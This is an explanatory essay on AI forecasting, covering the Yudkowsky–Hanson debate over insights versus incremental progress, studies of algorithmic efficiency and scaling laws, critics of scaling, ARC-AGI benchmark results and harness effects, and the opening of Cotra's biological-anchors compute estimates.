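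The search then starts from a better network, so it finds better moves to learn from. After three days and about 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He argued that DeepMind had improved the program by discarding all the Go theory that players had built up over centuries, and that the design had become simpler as well as stronger. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead without buying specialised parts from other companies, which he thought Hanson's view ruled out. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to playing far beyond them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself.

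Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool. Programmers already had several, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which beat people at particular tasks in many fields. In his experience, most software solves problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complications is the hard part. He had claimed only that tools of this kind wouldn't be enough, not that nobody would find another good one.

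AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program can do without accumulated human knowledge when it can generate its own experience. Go suits this approach unusually well because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board and every game ends with a clear winner. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating human players. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 learned by playing itself, but people designed rewards for intermediate achievements to guide it. By contrast, DeepMind's MuZero later matched the earlier programs at Go and chess without being given a simulator of the rules to search with, though neither it nor the other programs could learn an office job by self-play.

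In the discussion that followed, a reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would change his mind if AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex. One program couldn't show this, but later language models offer a longer series of systems to examine.

### Language models

Daniel Kokotajlo noted in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, off-the-shelf transformer with a lot of computing power beat many specialised language programs, even without further training on the tasks those programs were built for. Hanson had expected a broad system to need a large collection of specialised parts. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 went further toward simplicity and generality than he had argued for in 2008.

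But language models also need a lot of computation and an enormous amount of human writing, the things Yudkowsky thought mattered least. The computation used in leading machine-learning runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and nobody has trained anything like GPT-3 on a 1996 desktop. On description length, Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the learner and Hanson about the learned content.

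It is harder to judge who was right about the engineering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. A reader who reviewed the debate's predictions in 2023 sided with Hanson on this question for that reason, and judged Hanson's record slightly better overall. For each prediction, the reader asked whose view would have left someone more surprised by what happened. By that test, Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, while Hanson did better on computing power and on his forecast that AI designs would become standard enough for an improvement in one system to help the others.

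Other readers disagreed with the scoring. One answered that the central idea of the transformer was very simple, and that GPT-4 mostly added more computation and the engineering to handle it. He also argued that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy fixes that people later remove. Karpathy removed as much as possible to get his 200-line program. Another reader said that if Hanson's view were right, the success of deep learning itself should have been astonishing.

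They were partly answering different questions. Improvements might come in small steps, come from many different people, or result in a simple design, and any of these can be true without the others. A rocket depends on a few principles of physics but has thousands of parts. The 2023 review also found no clear passage from 2008 in which Yudkowsky predicted that a simple architecture would generalise widely, so he may deserve less credit for that prediction than he has claimed.

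### Good ideas in weak form

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, who accepts that insights matter but expects them to arrive less dramatically. Christiano argued that people usually find a valuable idea early, in a weak form that isn't worth much, and that its value grows as others improve it. If many well-funded teams are looking for anything that helps, one of them will probably try a poor version long before anyone has one that could transform the world. For example, the Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds, and airlines came years later.

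Yudkowsky has long used the nuclear chain reaction as his counterexample. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly fewer than one other to split on average, but grows exponentially if it causes slightly more, so a small change in the design can have an enormous effect. He sees human evolution as another threshold. In a 2018 essay on the speed of AI takeoff, Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees' ancestors for science or technology, so a sudden improvement in those abilities during human evolution is weak evidence about an industry that is trying to improve them.

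The two men managed to find one forecast on which they differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and DeepMind reached it, each solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky gains some credit for expecting faster progress, but the way it happened is closer to Christiano's picture, because DeepMind's systems had come within a point of the gold threshold a year earlier.

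The transformer also had weaker forerunners. Its main mechanism is attention, which lets a network compare each token directly with others and weigh their relevance. Researchers had added attention to older translation networks in 2014. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer kept attention and dropped the older machinery, and its model beat the best previous English–German system by about two points on a standard 100-point scale. This was a clear improvement, but few people could have inferred from it what transformers would do eight years later.

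### Citations and older measurements

Hanson has used citations to estimate how unevenly progress is spread across research papers. If AI depended on a few giant insights more than other fields do, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. He sees no sign of this.

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano showed in 2008 that if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same across very different fields. With the spread they measured, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations and the top 10% receive about 44%, so most citations go to papers outside the top 1%.

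The curve underestimates the most extreme cases, though. It implies that the most-cited of 100,000 papers should receive about 70 times the average number of citations. The transformer paper has well over 100,000 citations, which is probably more than a thousand times the average for papers of its year. Citations also measure attention from other researchers, not how much an idea improves a system.

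Katja Grace measured improvement more directly in 2013, by looking at chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports her findings. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, and the improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over several years. She warned that her figures were probably optimistic, since people tend to keep records for problems on which progress is fast. Smooth progress in these fields fits Hanson's view, but it can't show how many ideas produced it.

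### Which changes made language models more efficient

To find out, researchers have to examine the parts of the models separately. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A 2× gain means that the new method needs half as much training compute to match the old one's performance.

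Researchers trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components one at a time to see how much compute each had saved. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range to an earlier point in each layer. A better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) gave 1.67×, and a better way of marking word order gave 1.44×. Most other changes gave less.

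The separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, multiply to 21.7× over the older type of network. The measured total was only 7.9×, because how well each component works depends on the others around it. Adding estimates from other research for better data, better tokens and one further design change brought the total to about 76×. This left nearly all of the 22,000× unaccounted for at this small scale.

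The researchers then tested whether the gains grow with computing power. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, which read text in order and carry a memory forward from one token to the next. They measured each network's loss, a number that is higher when it predicts text less well, and subtracted the 1.9 that they estimated no model could remove. The rest followed the formula

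loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant and α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. They found α = 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks small, but its effect compounds:

1. To halve the remaining loss, a transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times as much compute.
2. An LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000 times as much.
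3. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18.

The measured advantage rose from 7.9× at a remaining loss of 3.4 to 29× at a remaining loss of 2.5. A transformer with the 2017 versions of four components had an α of 0.089, close to the modern value, so the later versions hardly changed the slope.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model. They also calculated the effect of a change in how developers divide compute between network size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into bigger networks. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that network size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

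| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Balancing network size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains multiply to about 3,360×. Two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which counts two successive gains of 10× equally. One of the two changes corrected a mistake in earlier advice.

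### How far to trust the result

The 3,360× is an extrapolation, because the biggest LSTM runs used about 10^17 operations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than the scale in the table. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, even with the measured loss at 10^16 operations held fixed. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930×. The two largest changes account for most of the gain across this range, so the conclusion that a few changes produced most of the gain is more secure than the estimate of its total size.

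Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, commenting on the earlier version, calls the extrapolation heroic but finds the general idea plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. Yet if efficiency had improved tenfold every year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. New algorithms alone could hardly explain that. A few changes whose benefits grow with scale could explain part of it, and better data could explain more.

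Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. The comparison also treats the change to the transformer as a single step, although it combined attention with several methods that other people had already developed. Hanson could fairly call the transformer a rearrangement of older ideas, though Yudkowsky could reply that the arrangement was the insight.

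### Better data and the small changes that make scale possible

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published a separate test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly documented model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained many combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0× and the newer recipes gave 3.7×. Multiplied together, those gains would be 44×, but the paper's yearly figure for the joint improvement works out to about 15× over the six years.

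All their recipes were transformers, so the experiment started after the largest change Gundlach and colleagues found. The modest gain from later recipes is therefore consistent with the earlier study. The large gain from data supports Hanson's case more, although it came from selecting and filtering text automatically, not from people writing down facts. The gain from data may also shrink in bigger models, which have room to learn from text that would waste a small model's capacity.

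Patel and Han point out that a measure of efficiency misses much of what small changes do. As networks grow, their internal numbers can become unstable, chips can run short of memory and training can become too slow to be practical. Many refinements prevent these failures, so they make a larger run possible even when they save no computation in a small one. A team can't benefit from the transformer's growing advantage if its training run keeps failing. A few changes can therefore account for most of the measured gain in efficiency even though hundreds of others are needed to obtain it.

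### Why scale changes the answer

If a method's benefit grows with scale, one insight can look like steady progress from many. Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the transformer and had only trained larger transformers each year. Their models would still have become more efficient every year relative to LSTMs of the same performance, but not relative to other transformers. The smooth curves that seem to support Hanson could therefore come from a few ideas and a steadily growing budget.

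This pattern also makes Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team overtaking the world from a basement less plausible. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithms together gave a gain of perhaps 20× at 10^16 operations, and the teams with the largest budgets gained the most. A team with the right idea but little computing power might not recognise its value, since a method can look mediocre in small experiments and excel in large ones.

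*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the limit with an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until compute grows too. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected computing budgets to keep growing. If budgets had stayed fixed, they might have looked for better small-scale methods and found some. The historical record can't settle this, because budgets never stayed fixed for long.

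Gundlach and colleagues' measurements stop in 2023, before the most important recent change. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to train LLMs to reason at length before replying. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first such models gained as much as they would have from about 10× more training compute, though each answer took much more computation. This change, too, had a weak early form, since researchers found in 2022 that prompting a model to write out its steps improved its answers. Nobody has yet broken down the gains since 2023 as thoroughly, so it's unclear whether reinforcement learning is a third large change or mainly another way to use more computation.

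## Whether a simple learning method plus scale is enough

Some researchers think it hardly matters whether reinforcement learning counts as a new idea. They believe existing learning methods are general enough, and that reaching AGI is now mostly a matter of scaling up computation, data and parameters while using much the same methods. On this view the learner is simple, and the main difficulty is paying for chips. Critics accept that scaling improves models but name particular abilities they think it can't supply.

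### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known historical argument for scaling comes from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, the most effective methods have been general ones that can use more and more computation. In chess, many researchers had tried to program in what good players understand, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

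Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Over the length of one research project, a team's computing power is roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge is often the quickest way to improve a program. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better. He names two such methods, search and learning.

In a passage that *The bitter lesson of AI research* reproduces, he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents. This combines a simple learner with complex learned content, as Karpathy's small LLM programs do.

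The history is a reason to prefer general methods, but it doesn't show that any particular method will reach AGI with enough computation. People still had to invent the transformer, and Sutton himself doubts that LLMs are the right method. He told Patel in 2025 that they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

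### The scaling hypothesis

After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made a stronger claim. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that once researchers have a design that scales well, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and the extra size kept bringing improvements, although most people, Branwen included, had expected diminishing returns.

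The argument for text goes roughly like this:

1. A network that learns to predict text first picks up crude patterns, such as which letters and words are common.
2. It then learns grammar and the usual subjects of different kinds of writing.
3. The errors that remain come increasingly from passages where the next word depends on a fact, a calculation or somebody's motives.
4. To reduce those errors further, the network has to learn to work out such things.

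Branwen contrasts this with the belief that researchers will have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time, and that computation only helps them find those parts.

Step 4 is the weak point. The network's score is an average over all the words, so the network can also improve it by memorising more names, dates and stock phrases. Text also leaves out much of what people know how to do. A network can therefore have low error on text and still have serious gaps, and nobody can tell from the average alone where they are.

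### What ten times the computation buys

The evidence behind the scaling hypothesis is a regularity called a scaling law. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are power laws, one in N and one in D. Each doubling of N shrinks the N term by a fixed proportion, and the D term shrinks with D in the same way.

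Chinchilla itself makes a good example:

1. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two power-law terms come to 0.0835 and 0.1632, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.937.
2. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, or 5.9 × 10^23 in this case. With ten times as much computation, developers can increase both N and D by √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens.
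3. The two terms fall to 0.0564 and 0.1182, and the predicted loss falls to 1.865.

Ten times the computation therefore reduces the loss by less than 4%, although the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by 29%. After another tenfold increase, that part would be about half its original size. The first tenfold increase raises the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct token from 14.4% to 15.5%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%.

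The gain per token is small, but it compounds over a whole passage. On a typical 500-token page, the larger model gives the actual text over a million billion times the probability that the smaller one does. We can't tell from the formula whether this gain comes from better reasoning or from knowing more trivia.

The numbers also vary with the experiment. Halving the removable loss takes a hundred times the computation in this example, while the much smaller transformers of Gundlach and colleagues would need about 1,700 times. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) suggests that the data determine how fast the loss falls. Simple linear networks provably learn the patterns that explain most of the variation first and the rarer patterns later, and the essay conjectures that ordinary networks behave similarly. On random data with a different mix of patterns, the loss falls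 at a different rate. If this is right, a smooth scaling law mostly reflects how common and rare patterns are distributed in human writing. Many learning methods would then follow a similar curve, so the curve wouldn't be evidence that researchers have found the one right method.

### From lower loss to general ability

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used scaling laws to accurately predict the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI said that other abilities remained hard to forecast.

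In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate the claim that errors fall as a power law of computation from the claim that new cognitive abilities emerge as errors fall. An experiment could refute the claim about errors. They argue that the claim about abilities isn't falsifiable, because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear or when, and so can always answer that the next model will have any ability the current one lacks.

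Some of the apparent surprises come from how researchers score the answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12% of such problems. At 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Accuracy on each step has improved gradually, but a chart of final answers looks as if a new ability has suddenly appeared.

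This makes the emergence of new abilities less mysterious, but it doesn't show that a simple learning method plus scale is enough for AGI. A forecaster who knew the loss of every model for the next ten years would still need to know what loss corresponds to AGI and whether text prediction can produce AGI at all, and nobody has measured either.

### What critics think scaling leaves out

François Chollet's objection starts from a definition. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it started with and how hard it is to generalise. In simplified form:

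intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system, and experience is the relevant data it has received since. The difficulty of generalising is how far the test situations go beyond both. The full definition uses description lengths, so nobody can compute it exactly. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero was highly skilled but learned inefficiently, because it played 4.9 million games in training, far more than any person could. Chollet argued that scaling gives a model more stored patterns without making it better at learning something truly new. He thought it also needed a way to build a new program for each unfamiliar problem, guided by what the network has learned.

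In 2024 François Chollet said that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and that LLMs had drawn attention away from other approaches. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026. Chollet has changed his estimate of progress considerably since making the remark.

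LeCun thinks scaling can't give language models a working model of the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to over 10^15 bytes, about 50 times as much as the text that trained a large LLM of a few years ago. He proposes training on video and similar data, with a network that predicts abstract features of what will happen next rather than every pixel. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to reason well, so a count of bytes can't show how much visual data intelligence needs.

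LeCun has also argued that a model which writes one token at a time must drift into error. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 1,000-token answer avoids one only 37% of the time. The argument holds only if the model can't correct its mistakes. Reasoning models often correct theirs, which is probably one reason they handle long problems better than his calculation suggests.

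The gaps on Hassabis's list are closer to everyday use. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. It can use what a person tells it during a conversation because the text remains in its context, the material it can process at one time. To keep that information longer, it needs notes or other external storage. Even a larger model with fixed parameters starts each new assignment with the same skills, instead of gradually getting better at the job as an employee does. By consistent reasoning, Hassabis means that a system that wins medals in mathematics should not then make elementary mistakes.

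In December 2025, Hassabis said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and could be all of it. However, he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He worries that models generalise much worse than people. He compared the models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, but has less general talent than a student who did well after 100 hours.

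He had earlier pointed out that there is only one internet. Using a thousand times Llama 3's training computation, with model size and data increased by the same factor, would require about 475 trillion tokens, or 32 times the 15 trillion used for Llama 3. Epoch AI has estimated the usable stock of public human writing at around 300 trillion tokens. Developers can instead train on model-generated text or on rewards from problems with checkable answers, but that changes the method as well as the scale.

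Chollet's and Sutskever's complaints overlap heavily, since a system that generalises well needs less experience. Both complaints may also overlap with the undiscovered core that Byrnes infers from the cortex. LeCun's missing world model and Hassabis's missing memory could be separate problems, or a better learner might solve both. Counting the names on such a list is therefore a poor way to estimate how many ideas are still missing.

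### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. It included a survey with 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The result shows that pure scaling was a minority view among those who replied. They weren't a random sample of the field. Academics have less experience than industrial laboratories in training the largest models, but also less financial reason to believe in them. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. Some respondents may have had in mind larger text predictors, while others may have included the reasoning models that had begun to appear a few months earlier.

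The question also doesn't distinguish people who expect a long search from people who think one modest addition would be enough. Hassabis could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI within a few years. The 76% therefore shows how many respondents doubted that the methods of early 2025 were enough, but not how much they thought was missing.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built a test to go with his definition, and he and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize to promote the test. Its first version, ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles need very little background knowledge, so memorised facts are of little use.

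For several years, scaling hardly improved scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in training compute. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation to answer. OpenAI had included most of the public practice puzzles in its training data.

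Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The released o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, scored 92.5% in July 2026. For *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and used about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time for each. ARC Prize tested o3 on a different set, so the program's score isn't directly comparable with o3's, but a small program that uses little computation can evidently do some of what the test measures.

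ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with simple games. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level depends on the number of actions:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions to finish a level, a model that needs 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. People solved all 135 games. The highest model score at release was 0.50% in ARC Prize's revised figures, though early reports gave 0.37%.

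| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's context management |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not specified |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not specified |
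| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not specified |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not specified |

The last four scores are from ARC Prize's results list, which gives one figure per model without the setup used, so they should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

### Two scores for the same model

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and what it can remember between actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one lets a model keep notes of its own choosing. The other also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories into summaries.

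OpenAI found in July that two settings greatly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. An earlier standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model produced to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the settings were already part of its ordinary products.

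In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out as unfair any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. An experiment with Duke University shows why the distinction matters. With a harness tailored to one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

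General harnesses may help other models just as much. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.16% to 99.95% when it used Strands' general-purpose software. The vendor is promoting that software, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, much of the difference between models in mid-2026 came from how well the surrounding software managed their memory.

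Comparisons with people also need care. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average is this low because the formula compares everyone with a very good player and squares the difference. Astra's lower score may therefore be above the human average, though it was measured on different games. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

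### What passing the test decides

Supporters of scaling can argue that the learning method wasn't missing anything, because a company's larger models do far better than its smaller ones. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 and its flagship Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, although the two probably share much of their training method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because companies also give their flagships more training of every kind, and the setup may have differed between the two runs.

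The history of ARC-AGI-1 fits better with the idea that developers added something besides scale. Over four years, making text predictors larger raised scores by about five percentage points. The large jump came when developers trained models to reason before answering. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, thinks that Astra contains another such addition. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. Marcus believes this vindicates his argument, which he has made for nearly a decade, that AI needs symbolic models of the world.

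But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its engineers designed that ability or it emerged from further training. If training alone produced the symbolic models, Marcus was right that a capable system needs them but wrong that researchers had to build them in. Marcus says that too little is known about how the system works, and that the key question is how robust the ability is.

Sutton's supporters could also accept that reasoning was an addition and still count it as a success, because reinforcement learning is the kind of method he recommended, a general one that improves with computation. Critics of scaling could say just as fairly that text prediction alone had stalled on these puzzles. The important fact for a forecast is that developers added reasoning quickly and within the existing paradigm.

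The tests may also have measured something narrower than they appeared to. Many models do well on ARC-AGI-2 and fail almost completely on its successor. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the older test and 2.55% on the newer one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. So a high score on the grid puzzles didn't mean that a model could learn unfamiliar things in general, and the same may be true of a high score on the games.

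Chollet's definition of intelligence divides skill by priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes within a game. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar generated games, and it would look like an efficient learner because most of its experience came before the test. Commenters on Hacker News quote a February 2026 post in which Chollet expected the test to last about a year and warned that scores would rise fast if large laboratories targeted it. Scores did rise fast, but developers don't publish enough about their training to show how much of the rise came from targeting the test.

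A 2025 comment on *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* proposed that failing such a test shows a system isn't AGI, but passing doesn't show that it is. The results since then support the claim about passing. The claim about failing needs a qualification. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly partly because the harness kept erasing its reasoning, which would make a person do badly too.

### Chollet's view after Astra

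When the test came out, before scores on it rose, Chollet said that rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He kept to this in September, when he said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports. Beam AI adds that he saw genuinely new behaviour in Astra's reasoning, especially its efficient modelling of unfamiliar games, but declined to call Astra AGI because so far there were only benchmark scores. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI either, and said at the test's launch that even top scores would not be proof of AGI.

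He is therefore much less pessimistic than the 2024 remark suggests. He still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, but he now expects AI to reach that point sooner.

The results bear much less on the other critics' claims. ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and clear goals on a flat grid, so they provide little evidence about LeCun's claims regarding the physical world. A model can play a whole game with fixed parameters, as long as its notes or context hold what it has learned. This kind of memory is useful, and the effect of the harness shows that ordinary engineering can supply some of it. But Hassabis wants systems that keep learning from experience, and short games can't show whether notes and summaries would be enough for months of work.

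ARC Prize is considering how its next test could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. The first scores will be more informative than later ones, because developers won't yet have had a chance to train for the test. Models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 when they were new, then caught up within about sixteen months on the first and six months on the second. If the models of late 2026 do well on an unfamiliar kind of test at the first attempt, the case that scaling has produced a general learner will be much stronger. If they start near zero again and recover within months, developers are probably still closing one gap at a time, but faster.

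## Forecasts that put a measurable quantity in place of the question

Some forecasters try to avoid asking how many gaps remain. They choose something measurable, estimate how much of it human-level AI would need, and extend the trend until it reaches that amount. Of the two best-known forecasts of this kind, one measures difficulty by the computation used in training and the other by the length of the tasks AI can complete. Both still depend on assumptions about how complex intelligence is.

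### The brain's computation

In 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. That September, her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020) presented a model that estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" and when somebody could afford it. She used the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

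She began with the brain. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated how many operations (FLOP) per second a computer would need to match it, given the right software. One of his methods counts signals:

1. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. Each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.
3. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

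Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 was needed. The condition about software matters a great deal, because a supercomputer first reached 10^15 operations a second in 2008, when nobody knew how to write such software. Cotra used 10^16 for an artificial system because she expected early designs to be less efficient than the brain.

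### Four kinds of anchor

An anchor, in Cotra's model, is a biological quantity that suggests how much computation training would take.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all the nervous systems that led to people. If about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, most of them as simple as worms and using 10^4 operations a second, together they used 10^25 operations a second. Over a billion years, that adds up to roughly 10^41 operations.

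For the neural network anchors, Cotra based the network's size on the brain and its data requirements on machine learning. The training compute then depends on how much experience a data point must contain to show whether the system did well. In round numbers, suppose the system has 3 × 10^14 parameters, needs one data point for each, and runs at 10^16 operations per second. Training then takes 3 × 10^30 operations for each second of experience in a data point. The total is about 10^32 operations if a data point lasts half a minute, 10^35 if it lasts a working day and 10^38 if it lasts a year.

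The genome anchor sets the number of parameters by the size of the genome, which is small, but it assumes each data point lasts years, because feedback in evolution comes from whole lives. The resulting estimate is about 10^33 FLOP of training compute.

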